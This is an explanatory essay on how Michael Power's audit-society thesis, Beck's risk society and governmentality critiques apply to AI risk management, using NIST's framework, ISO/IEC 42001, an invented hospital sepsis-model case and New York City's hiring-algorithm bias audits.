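# Audit Society, Risk Society and Governmentality Critiques of AI Risk Management

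## What AI risk management is, and the question its critics ask

AI risk management is the work organizations do to find out what harm an AI system might cause, reduce that harm, and keep a record of having done so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance for industry, published a widely used outline of this work, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023. The framework takes its definition of risk management from an international standard: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Under this definition, managers control the organization directly and the AI system only through the organization. Risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences.

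Since the late 1970s, several groups of social theorists have asked what risk management does besides reducing risk. They argue, roughly, that organizations can end up documenting safety instead of improving it, and that people who follow a procedure can no longer be held accountable for what happens. Their best-known works are not about AI. Whether their arguments apply to AI risk management depends on what it consists of in practice, which is easiest to see by following a single risk from start to finish.

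### One risk, from register to sign-off

Practitioners usually divide AI risk management into five activities: identifying a risk, assessing it, treating it, monitoring it and documenting all of this. Suppose a hospital wants to install a model that ranks every patient arriving in the emergency department by urgency, based on their vital signs and notes. The model has to catch sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within hours. Older patients with sepsis often have no fever, so a model trained mostly on data from younger patients may rank them too low. The hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, 200 of them aged 75 or over. The hospital and all its figures are invented.

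A geriatrician on the project team raises the worry, and the safety officer enters it in the risk register, a running list that gives each risk a description, a score, an owner and a deadline. This step is called identification, and it falls under "map", one of four functions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what organizations should do. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could hurt.

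To assess the risk (NIST's "measure"), the team runs the model on last year's records. The model misses 40 of the 800 younger patients and 60 of the 200 older ones, 10 percent of all cases in total. The hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate no more than 8 percent. It had to set this limit itself because NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to organizations, their sectors and the law.

Risk treatment comes under "manage", where NIST names four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting. The hospital could avoid the risk by dropping the model, or transfer it through a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors. It chooses to mitigate the risk by lowering the score at which the model raises an alert for anyone aged 75 or over. On the same records, the model now misses 20 older patients instead of 60, but raises more false alarms. The owner records those 20 in the register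 as part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. The medical director then reads and signs the file. NIST asks for this step, in which someone determines whether deployment should proceed and executive leadership takes responsibility for the decision.

Monitoring starts once the model is in use. Each month an analyst compares the model's alerts with the patients' final diagnoses and reports the share of sepsis cases the model missed. Every step produces a document, so documentation is not a separate stage. NIST asks the organization to document something in fifteen of the eighteen items under "map". The remaining function, "govern", covers the policies, roles and training that support the other functions.

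### Process evidence and outcome evidence

The hospital's file contains two kinds of evidence. The register entry, the owner's name and the director's signature are process evidence, which shows that a prescribed procedure exists or that people followed it. The counts of missed patients are outcome evidence, which shows how a system behaves or how much harm it causes.

Suppose the vendor ships an update soon after sign-off. The new version distributes its scores differently, so the lower alert threshold the hospital set for older patients now misses many of them. The model also performs slightly better on younger patients.

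| Sepsis cases missed | Before treatment | At sign-off | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 (800 patients) | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 32 (4%) |
| 75 and over (200 patients) | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) | 44 (22%) |
| All (1,000 patients) | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) | 76 (7.6%) |

An auditor who visits at the end of that year and checks procedure will find nothing wrong. The risk has an owner, the test report is on file, the threshold matches the one on file, and the twelve monthly reports are signed and dated. The overall miss rate has risen but remains under 8 percent. It has more than doubled among older patients, the group that the register entry was about.

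The monthly report is also outcome evidence, but it misses the change because it combines all ages. NIST's guidance permits this, stating that accuracy measurements "may include disaggregation of results for different data segments". A hospital that carefully applied NIST's whole list could well have caught the change, since the list also includes monitoring a system's behavior in production and using field data to spot declines. But NIST lets users pick the items that suit their resources, and a hospital can satisfy many of them by producing a document. The invented hospital therefore shows only that outcomes can worsen even when the process evidence is complete. How often this happens in real organizations is an empirical question.

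### Who asks for the cycle

Much of the demand comes from voluntary guidance, and the NIST framework is the leading American example. No inspector checks whether an organization uses it. The text is also open to political revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST is now preparing a new version.

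Certifiable standards go further, because an organization can pay an outside body to confirm that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organizations published in December 2023, sets requirements for the policies, roles and reviews an organization uses to manage AI. A timeline in Schlenoff's keynote for the American National Standards Institute's innovation summit dates ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for the certifiers, to 2025. Schlenoff also notes that as of February 2026 no consensus standards existed for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own.

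The European Union's AI Act, a product law in force since August 2024, makes the cycle a condition of sale for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for emergency patient triage. The Act bans a few practices and requires risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. A conformity assessment is a procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. Most providers carry out the assessment themselves, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University.

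Some laws require an outside check. New York City, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. In bank supervision, the state sends its own examiners instead. The US bank regulator, the OCC (2026), wrote a framework for examiners who look at banks' AI. It has separate headings for performance monitoring and for "Documentation & Auditability", so it covers both kinds of evidence.

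Finally, the companies that build the most capable models have written rules for themselves. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others published frontier safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. These are plans to test models for dangerous abilities and act on the results.

### Power, Beck and the Foucauldian tradition

In the 1990s, Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, began writing about the spread of auditing. *The Audit Society* (1999) traces that spread to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver. *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) extends this work to risk. Power asks what organizations do when they must prove to outsiders that they are in control, and whether the proof protects the public or the organization.

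The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident, but he had conceived it a few years earlier (RCC Perspectives, *Revisiting Risk Society*, 2011). Beck studied the dangers that modernization itself produces. In *World at Risk*, he writes of "manufactured uncertainties" that people often cannot see or feel. He asks whether the institutions that create such dangers can calculate them at all. His answer, in *Living in and coping with world risk society* (2011), was scornful. He described science, the state, business and the military as trying "to anticipate what cannot be anticipated".

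Michel Foucault, a French philosopher and historian, introduced the word "governmentality" in lectures in Paris in 1978 for the ways of thinking and the techniques that states and others use to steer conduct. Later scholars, including François Ewald and Nikolas Rose, studied insurance and risk assessment as such techniques. They ask what people start to do, and to expect of themselves, once someone has described a problem as a risk. They are less concerned with whether the estimate of the risk is correct.

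### Substitution and displacement

Critics of risk management often run together two claims that need different evidence.

The substitution claim is that documents replace safety, and its premises are plausible enough. Outsiders can rarely observe how safe a system is, but they can read a file, so they grant approvals, contracts and certificates on the strength of it. Staff time is limited, so some of it moves from the system to the file, and readers come to treat a complete file as proof of a safe system. Power's *Organized Uncertainty* (2008) argues that risk management has created new demands for proof of action, and that its rise owes more to accountability and legitimacy than to real dangers. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the related charge that AI risk management is becoming detached from the protection of the public, because each company reduces hazards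 in its own component and nobody checks whether harm falls. The essay compares this to the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, when the United States spent $14.5 billion on flood control although hollowed-out public services had also contributed to the deaths. The hospital could make the same mistake, for instance by tuning its alerts while leaving too few nurses to answer them.

Displacement is the claim that procedure replaces personal responsibility. Each participant has a task and can show that they did it. When harm follows, investigators check whether everyone complied, and if everyone did, nobody has to defend the judgment that led to the harm. Power argued in 2004 that internal controls "create incentives for responsibility avoidance via formal modes of compliance". He thought the problem was so hard to undo because professionals who protect themselves in this way are acting rationally,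 and he did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

Either claim can be true without the other. If the hospital's miss rate rises while its paperwork remains perfect, and the medical director loses her job over it, documents have replaced safety but responsibility has stayed where it was. Responsibility can also move while safety improves. This happens if the miss rate falls every year but the family of one missed patient finds that no one will answer for the decision to use the model. Miss rates help test the substitution claim, but testing the displacement claim requires looking at who pays, who explains and who loses a job.

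Each claim also has an obvious reply. The register led to a test of a geriatrician's hunch, and the test found the 30 percent. A procedure that names an owner can also make one person responsible where before there was only a committee, which is the purpose of NIST's items on roles and leadership. Power's evidence is not strong enough to rule out these replies. His 2004 lecture rested on prominent crises, new regulations and a reading of old accounting magazines that he himself called impressionistic. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discussed the criticism that in the earlier book he had picked cases where the effect was already present and had offered no theory of the mechanism behind it.

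### The view that AI has too little risk management

Other writers think that AI suffers from the opposite problem. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, described developers' practices as a good first step that had developed in isolation. It argued that engineers think about the technology first and the risk second. They test a model without working out who would misuse it and how, so they can overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it. Unlike banks, developers also did not normally assign an owner to each area of risk. The commentary recommended adopting committees of risk owners from finance, separate internal and external audit teams from large enterprises, and a method from cybersecurity that analyzes the attacker and the defenses separately.

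An earlier survey, Budish's *AI's Risky Business* (2021), supports part of this diagnosis. It covered some 35 prominent sets of AI principles and a few later documents. Nearly a third of them made risk central, and none adequately explained how to define or measure it under uncertainty. Budish distinguished quantifying risk from settling it through discussion among the people affected, and he wanted AI governance to lean toward discussion rather than more measurement.

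Both the commentary and the Knight essay fault developers for examining the model and neglecting the setting in which people use it, but they propose different remedies. The commentary would add owners, committees and auditors. The Knight essay doubts that companies can do the job alone and calls for outsiders with relevant expertise to share in the decisions. Power would presumably warn that new committees and auditors create more paperwork. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare harm in organizations that follow such procedures with harm in organizations that do not. When NIST published its framework in 2023, it left measuring whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy to future work.

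## Auditability: reshaping a system so that it can be checked

Power's explanation of how documents come to replace safety rests on auditability. An organization or a system is auditable when people have arranged and recorded it so that an auditor can check it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, want AI developers to make their systems more auditable, and they blame the lack of auditability on opaque models, poor documentation and a lack of standard audit tools. An organization usually has to change before anyone can audit it, and Power, who is warier of auditability, asks what that change does to its work. Verma and colleagues quote his 1996 description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

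### From distrust to comfort

Power set out the argument in a 1994 chapter and expanded it in *The Audit Society* (1997). In *There is no such thing as an audit society* (2007), Maltby works through the chapter step by step to attack it, and her summary makes its logic easy to follow.

The argument starts with distrust of company managers. Shareholders cannot watch them, so they pay an auditor to check the accounts. In Power's history, this model spread to the British public sector in the Thatcher era. Ministers gave public bodies more say over their own affairs but still wanted central control, and audit seemed to allow both.

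Outsiders now wanted more accountability than direct inspection could provide. A ministry, for example, cannot watch every lesson in every school. Organizations therefore describe their work in a form that outsiders can check. They set objectives, choose measures, monitor them and report the results, and the auditor checks whether this process exists and runs as described. Power calls this the control of control, because the auditor examines the organization's own checking system instead of its activity. Financial auditors had already been moving in this direction. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of the field, dates the rise of risk-based auditing, which assesses an organization's processes, to the 1980s.

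The auditor who found nothing wrong at the invented hospital with the sepsis model worked this way. Her needs also affect what the hospital measures, because managers prefer measures that leave a clear record. Over time, those measures come to define good work. Power wrote that the performance of the organization under audit "is reduced to the possibility of being audited".

The public takes comfort from hearing that an audit has taken place, although people rarely learn what the auditor looked at or how good the audit was. When something goes wrong, they tend to ask for more audits.

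The early steps of this argument describe a real limit on what outsiders can observe. The claim that checkable measures make work worse is weaker. A hospital that improves a well-chosen measure also improves its care, so Power has to show that organizations often choose measures badly or pursue them at the expense of everything else.

### Decoupling, colonization and the expectations gap

Power describes two ways an audit can fail. One is decoupling, in which the organization keeps the audited paperwork separate from the work it describes, and the work does not change. Suppose the nurses at the hospital grow tired of false alarms and mute the model's alerts. The model still raises them, so the analyst can still compare them with the patients' diagnoses. Every monthly report remains accurate, but nobody who reads the file can tell that the nurses no longer hear the alerts.

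Colonization is the opposite effect, in which the demands of the audit reshape the work. Suppose the auditor asks for proof that nurses consider each alert, and the hospital responds by making them write a justification whenever they overrule the model, but not when they agree with it. A nurse with a full waiting room soon learns to agree, even when her own judgment would have been better.

An audit can also mislead people without changing anything inside the organization. Accountants speak of an expectations gap between what auditors do and what readers of the accounts think auditors do. Many readers expect an audit to uncover fraud or warn of a coming collapse, and it often does neither. Power adds that the gap benefits auditors, who can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators, who can point to a high level of assurance.

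AI certification already has such a gap. SGS, a company that sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, says that certification enables clients to "implement AI safely". But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to the law and standards in this field, explains that the certificate attests that a process for handling AI risks has been documented and audited, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

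### What the critics found wrong

Maltby's first complaint is that Power never defines audit. He wrote that its significance "is not located in a 'definition' of its role", which allowed him to treat financial, medical and environmental audits as one phenomenon. She mocks the result by adding a gym's audit of its customers' muscles and a Scottish school project in which pupils audit their own snacks. The complaint is serious because, if everything called an audit counts as one, nobody can tell whether audits have multiplied or the word is just used more often. The narrower idea of control of control survives the objection better, because one can observe whether an auditor examined an activity or only the system for monitoring it. The same vagueness troubles people who favor auditing AI. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warn that audits of algorithms will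 not reduce harm while the meaning of "audit" remains ambiguous.

Her second complaint is historical. Power presents the audit of company accounts as the model for all other audits, but England's royal Exchequer was already carrying out audits in the twelfth century. Audit also did not always serve people at the top. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton companies in Oldham gave each shareholder one vote, and amateur auditors from among the shareholders checked the books. Local newspapers printed the accounts, which small investors relied on heavily. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out the small ones and changed the rules to one vote per share. They preferred inside knowledge and financial controls to audit. Audit in Oldham had given information to people who could not get it otherwise. In Maltby's view, Power leaves out the ordinary investors and employees who would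 gain if audits worked better. Even an audit that a company pays for can produce unwelcome findings, as when Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam in 1997.

The evidence for the thesis was also thin. Maltby cites a 2004 study in which Hood and colleagues examined public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They called the thesis a textbook case of choosing examples because they show the expected effect.

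Finally, Maltby questions the critics' motives. Power's typical victim of audit is a senior professional with years of training who wonders why nobody trusts her anymore. Maltby hears in this "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This does not refute Power, because a self-serving complaint can still be correct. But unless patients, pupils or customers are also worse off, it is a reason to discount professionals' reports that audits waste their time.

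### Power's revisions and the audit trail

Power returned to the thesis in 2000 in an essay subtitled "Second Thoughts". In 2003 he acknowledged that the evidence of audit's harmful effects was growing but far from complete. He also urged researchers to concentrate on finding such effects, which would have worsened the problem of one-sided examples. In 2024 Power listed his focus on Britain as another weakness critics had raised.

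Power answered the charge that his theory lacked a mechanism with a model of the audit trail, published in 2021. An audit trail is the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a reported figure back to the events behind it. Power treats it as a "formative process", meaning that an organization takes shape partly through creating the trail. This moves the theory from national politics to daily routines. A researcher could test it by watching which records people in an office make, and what they stop doing in order to make them.

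Many of these records are now digital. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, considered whether the thesis needs adjusting for this, and argued that the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. AI developers can automate much of the trail. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a "system card" describing each AI system's hazards and known biases, which the developer's software would ideally generate and update automatically. The paper presents the card as a way to meet the documentation requirements of ISO/IEC 42001.

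Automation weakens one premise of the original argument. If software writes the file, staff spend less time on it, and decoupling becomes harder because the record comes from the work itself. But software can record only what it can detect, such as when an engineer approved a change, and not whether she understood it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Power developed his concepts long before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so applying them to the standard is an extrapolation, but they fit it closely. The standard covers the policies, roles and reviews that make up an organization's "AI management system". According to its introduction, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces unchanged, a conforming organization "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that a certificate typically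 lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What an auditor can verify | What the organization decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | A written scope | Which systems and activities fall within it |
| 5. Leadership | An AI policy and assigned responsibilities | What the policy permits |
| 6. Planning | Risk criteria, a risk assessment, a treatment plan and an impact assessment | How much risk is acceptable |
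| 7. Support | Resources, proof of staff competence, control of documents | How much competence the work requires |
| 8. Operation | Repeated assessments, and monitoring of whether controls work | How often to reassess |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring results, internal audits and management reviews | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Records of failures to conform and of corrections | Which corrections to make |

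An annex adds 38 controls, which are measures for treating risk, and 25 of them require the organization to document something. The organization may leave controls out if it justifies this in writing. The control on testing requires the organization to define and document its test measures and to specify criteria for their use. The guidance for this control mentions acceptable error rates but sets none. Under the guidance, a system "should be evaluated against the documented criteria", and if it falls short, the organization should reconsider or manage the deficiencies.

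The standard does leave room for outcome evidence. Its definition of performance includes the results of using AI systems, and the impact assessment has to cover consequences for individuals and societies. The guidance also mentions the needs of elderly people. These provisions are relevant to the hospital, whose model missed 22 percent of sepsis cases among older patients after the vendor's update. Clause 8 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, so a careful auditor could find that the hospital never assessed the update, which might lead someone to discover the missed cases. Her objection, though, would be to the missing assessment rather than the missed cases. If the hospital then assessed the update, judged the 22 percent acceptable under its own criteria and recorded the decision, she might have no further grounds for withholding the certificate.

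Control of control extends beyond her, and every layer moves the checking further from the model. Clause 9 requires the hospital to audit itself, and the outside certifier checks those internal audits along with everything else. An accreditation body then checks the certifier. In India, the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) does this partly with a form, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each rule, the certifier lists the document in which it addresses that rule, and the form has a column for marking compliance "Yes/No". Many of the rules come from ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers.

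But ISO/IEC 42006 also requires audit teams to be competent to trace signs of incidents with serious effects on people back to the responsible part of the management system. An auditor who does this starts from a harm and looks for the procedure that failed, using evidence about outcomes to judge evidence about process. It is not known how often auditors trace incidents this way. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language model applications, calls the evidence on adoption thin.

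A few studies do report benefits from adopting the standard. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, cites research in logistics and clinical settings that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. Power would expect the gains in reputation and trust, since he thinks audits produce comfort. The gain in resilience would count against his view if the researchers measured it by what happened during failures and not by what managers said about those failures.

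### Testing the model itself

Control of control made sense to auditors because they could not inspect the activity itself, but with AI they often can. A school inspector sees a handful of lessons, whereas a tester with access to a model can run it on thousands of cases overnight and repeat the tests after every update. Methods for judging the system itself already exist. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organization Fraunhofer for assessing an AI application on six dimensions, including fairness, reliability and safety. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for AI that controls physical machines, leaves the auditor's conformity finding unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of how well the evidence supports confidence in the system.

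Direct testing weakens Power's argument considerably, because outsiders no longer have to rely on the organization's description of itself, although they still need access. But an organization can also aim at a test score. If hospitals buy only models that miss no more than 8 percent of cases on a known set of records, vendors have a reason to tune their models to those records, and the score can improve without any improvement in care. The score is evidence of outcomes for the test cases, and how well it predicts outcomes for next winter's patients depends on how closely they resemble those cases. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the cases secret, replacing them regularly and comparing scores with later diagnoses, but if nobody does this, the test score takes over the role of the signed monthly report.

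Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how people built it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that Anthropic and OpenAI hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering model development, but that the standard does not address whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Decoupling could happen here even when the paperwork is complete, since people can approve every change on the record without understanding any of them.

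Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to the way a model is trained, and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. They compare it to a thesis defense. A failing grade would halt work on that piece until the team had fixed the problem, and a unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release models. These audits would test understanding, which logs and test scores don't capture. They would also give teams a new performance to prepare for, and Power would expect teams to become good at explaining the kinds of work auditors like to pick. Because auditors choose the work and people have to answer without help, such preparation would probably require at least some real understanding.

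### Audit-washing and theater

Power argues that a conscientious auditor and an honest company can produce decoupling even when the audit is done well. The charge of audit-washing is narrower. Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the German Marshall Fund edition of their paper, applies it to audits that are inadequate or lack clear standards, and that let a company "claim credit without doing the work". On this account, the fault lies in the particular audit, so better audits would fix it. Goodman and Trehu call for rules on who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it takes place and which standards apply. They hope audits will transform technology as financial audits transformed business in the twentieth century. Power, who built his theory on the failings of financial audits, has much less faith in that precedent.

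One of their cases is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against the company during the same period, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. This type of assessment measures a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard. ISO/IEC 42001 allows some of the same discretion, since each organization sets its own risk criteria.

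Their longer case, Facebook's civil rights audit, fits the label less well. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In July 2020 the auditors delivered an 89-page report that was often severely critical, and Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. Few readers could have found the report reassuring. The case shows that an honest audit may change little if nobody can enforce its findings.

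*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay from the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that even rigorous audits cannot settle whether an algorithm is fair. One reason is that auditors must choose among measures of fairness that conflict, for example, when a tool predicts which defendants will commit another crime and two groups reoffend at different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
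|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk and reoffend | 400 (80% of those labeled) | 160 (80% of those labeled) |
| Labeled high risk but do not reoffend | 100 (20% of the 500 who do not reoffend) | 40 (5% of the 800 who do not reoffend) |

A high-risk label is correct 80 percent of the time in both groups, and the tool misses 20 percent of reoffenders in both. An auditor who compares the groups on either figure will pass the tool. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B. A tool that makes mistakes cannot equalize all three figures if the groups reoffend at different rates. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use, was about which figures should be equal. The news organization ProPublica objected to the tool's false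 alarms among Black defendants, while the developer answered that its predictions were about equally accurate across racial groups.

According to the essay, audit firms choose the measures that suit their clients, audits ignore the history behind the data, and the finished report shields the system from further questions. It proposes giving the people affected a say in whether and how organizations use such systems. The point about conflicting measures is sound, and it also applies to auditors without clients, such as ProPublica. The claim that audits in general change nothing rests on a few well-known failures, a weakness critics also found in Power's early work. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits by many kinds of auditors, found that academic studies often had less impact than audits by journalists, civil society, government and industry. Some audits therefore do have effects, and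 power helps to explain which ones, since the review named the auditors' relationships with the audited company and the people affected as one of the most influential factors in an audit's impact.

Different evidence would refute each of these arguments. A company can answer a charge of audit-washing by showing that an independent auditor applied an outside standard and that the system later behaved as the auditor had concluded. Power's theory is harder to refute, because decoupling covers cases where the work stays the same and colonization covers cases where it changes. But it cannot easily explain an improvement that extends beyond the audited measure. If certified hospitals began to miss fewer sepsis cases than similar uncertified ones, including among patient groups that no report singled out, he would be wrong about those hospitals. The theater argument would fail if audits regularly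 led companies to repair or withdraw unfair systems and harm fell as a result, even where the people affected had no say. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring algorithms are one place to look for such effects.

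## New York City's hiring-algorithm audits as a test

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is a demanding test of Power's argument because its auditors are supposed to measure outcomes for applicants, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine how an organization manages its AI. Applying Power's concepts to the law is an extrapolation, as it was for the standard.

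### What the law requires, and who decides whether it applies

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The bill, *Int. No. 1894-A*, introduced the term "automated employment decision tool" for software that scores, classifies or ranks people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor each year, meaning one with no financial stake in the company or the result, and post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that a tool will assess them. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

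These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from vendors. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. An auditor may therefore need data held only by the vendor, which has no duty to share it.

The law covers a tool only if it serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. All three conditions depend on how the employer makes decisions, so two employers can lease the same tool and only one of them will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. According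 to a briefing by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law*, employers can properly say that the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

Civil society groups had warned the city that employers could use the "substantially assist" test to declare themselves exempt. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules for *Auditing Work* and found frequent calls to drop the test for this reason. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city kept it.

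### What an impact ratio measures

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 0.20 and 0.15, and the impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

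US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may be harming a group. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out. Local Law 144 requires the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, but not for age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio as low as 0.30 has complied with this law and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

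An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks suitable people. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for all large groups, but the employer would learn nothing about who could do the job. The ratio also does not cover what recruiters do with the applicants the tool selects.

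Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. But employers set their own cutoffs, which can be much higher than the median. The following figures are invented.

| | Men (1,000) | Women (1,000) | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
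| Score in the top 10 percent | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would interview women at about half the rate of men. The employer would not have to disclose this disparity in the published summary.

### Employers that published nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers verified what they found.

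| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Some of the 95 percent of employers with a missing document may have broken no law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted the documents where the students did not find them. Some of these are breaches and others are legal, but outsiders cannot tell them apart. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but nobody knows how many employers the law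 covers.

The sample is also limited because employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and hiring for shops or warehouses may work differently. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools more widely but chose not to use them for New York jobs in order to comply.

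Some employers probably did hide bad results. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This can be sensible for the employer, because publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under federal law, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers found in published reports were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly favorable audits. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

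A later, larger collection of audits makes concealment look less common. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that 53 percent of published audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures measure different things, since one audit can report dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. Still, many organizations published results that could embarrass them.

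### Audits that measured little

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search produced 44 reports containing 116 audits, though they probably missed some and could not study unpublished ones. Their main finding is that many audits revealed little about how an employer's tool treated its applicants, often without breaking any rule.

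One problem was the source of the data. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16 percent used invented or borrowed "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In some of these audits, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Such an audit resembles the lottery described above, because its ratios will tend toward 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

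The rules let an auditor pool real records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could in theory post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers often could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

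Many applicants had also not stated their race or sex. This affected 83 percent of the audits, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those counted. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, but another 500 applicants did not give their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 180 / 1,500 = 0.12, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 680 / 1,500 = 0.453, and the ratio would rise to 2.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognized that the missing applicants were unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

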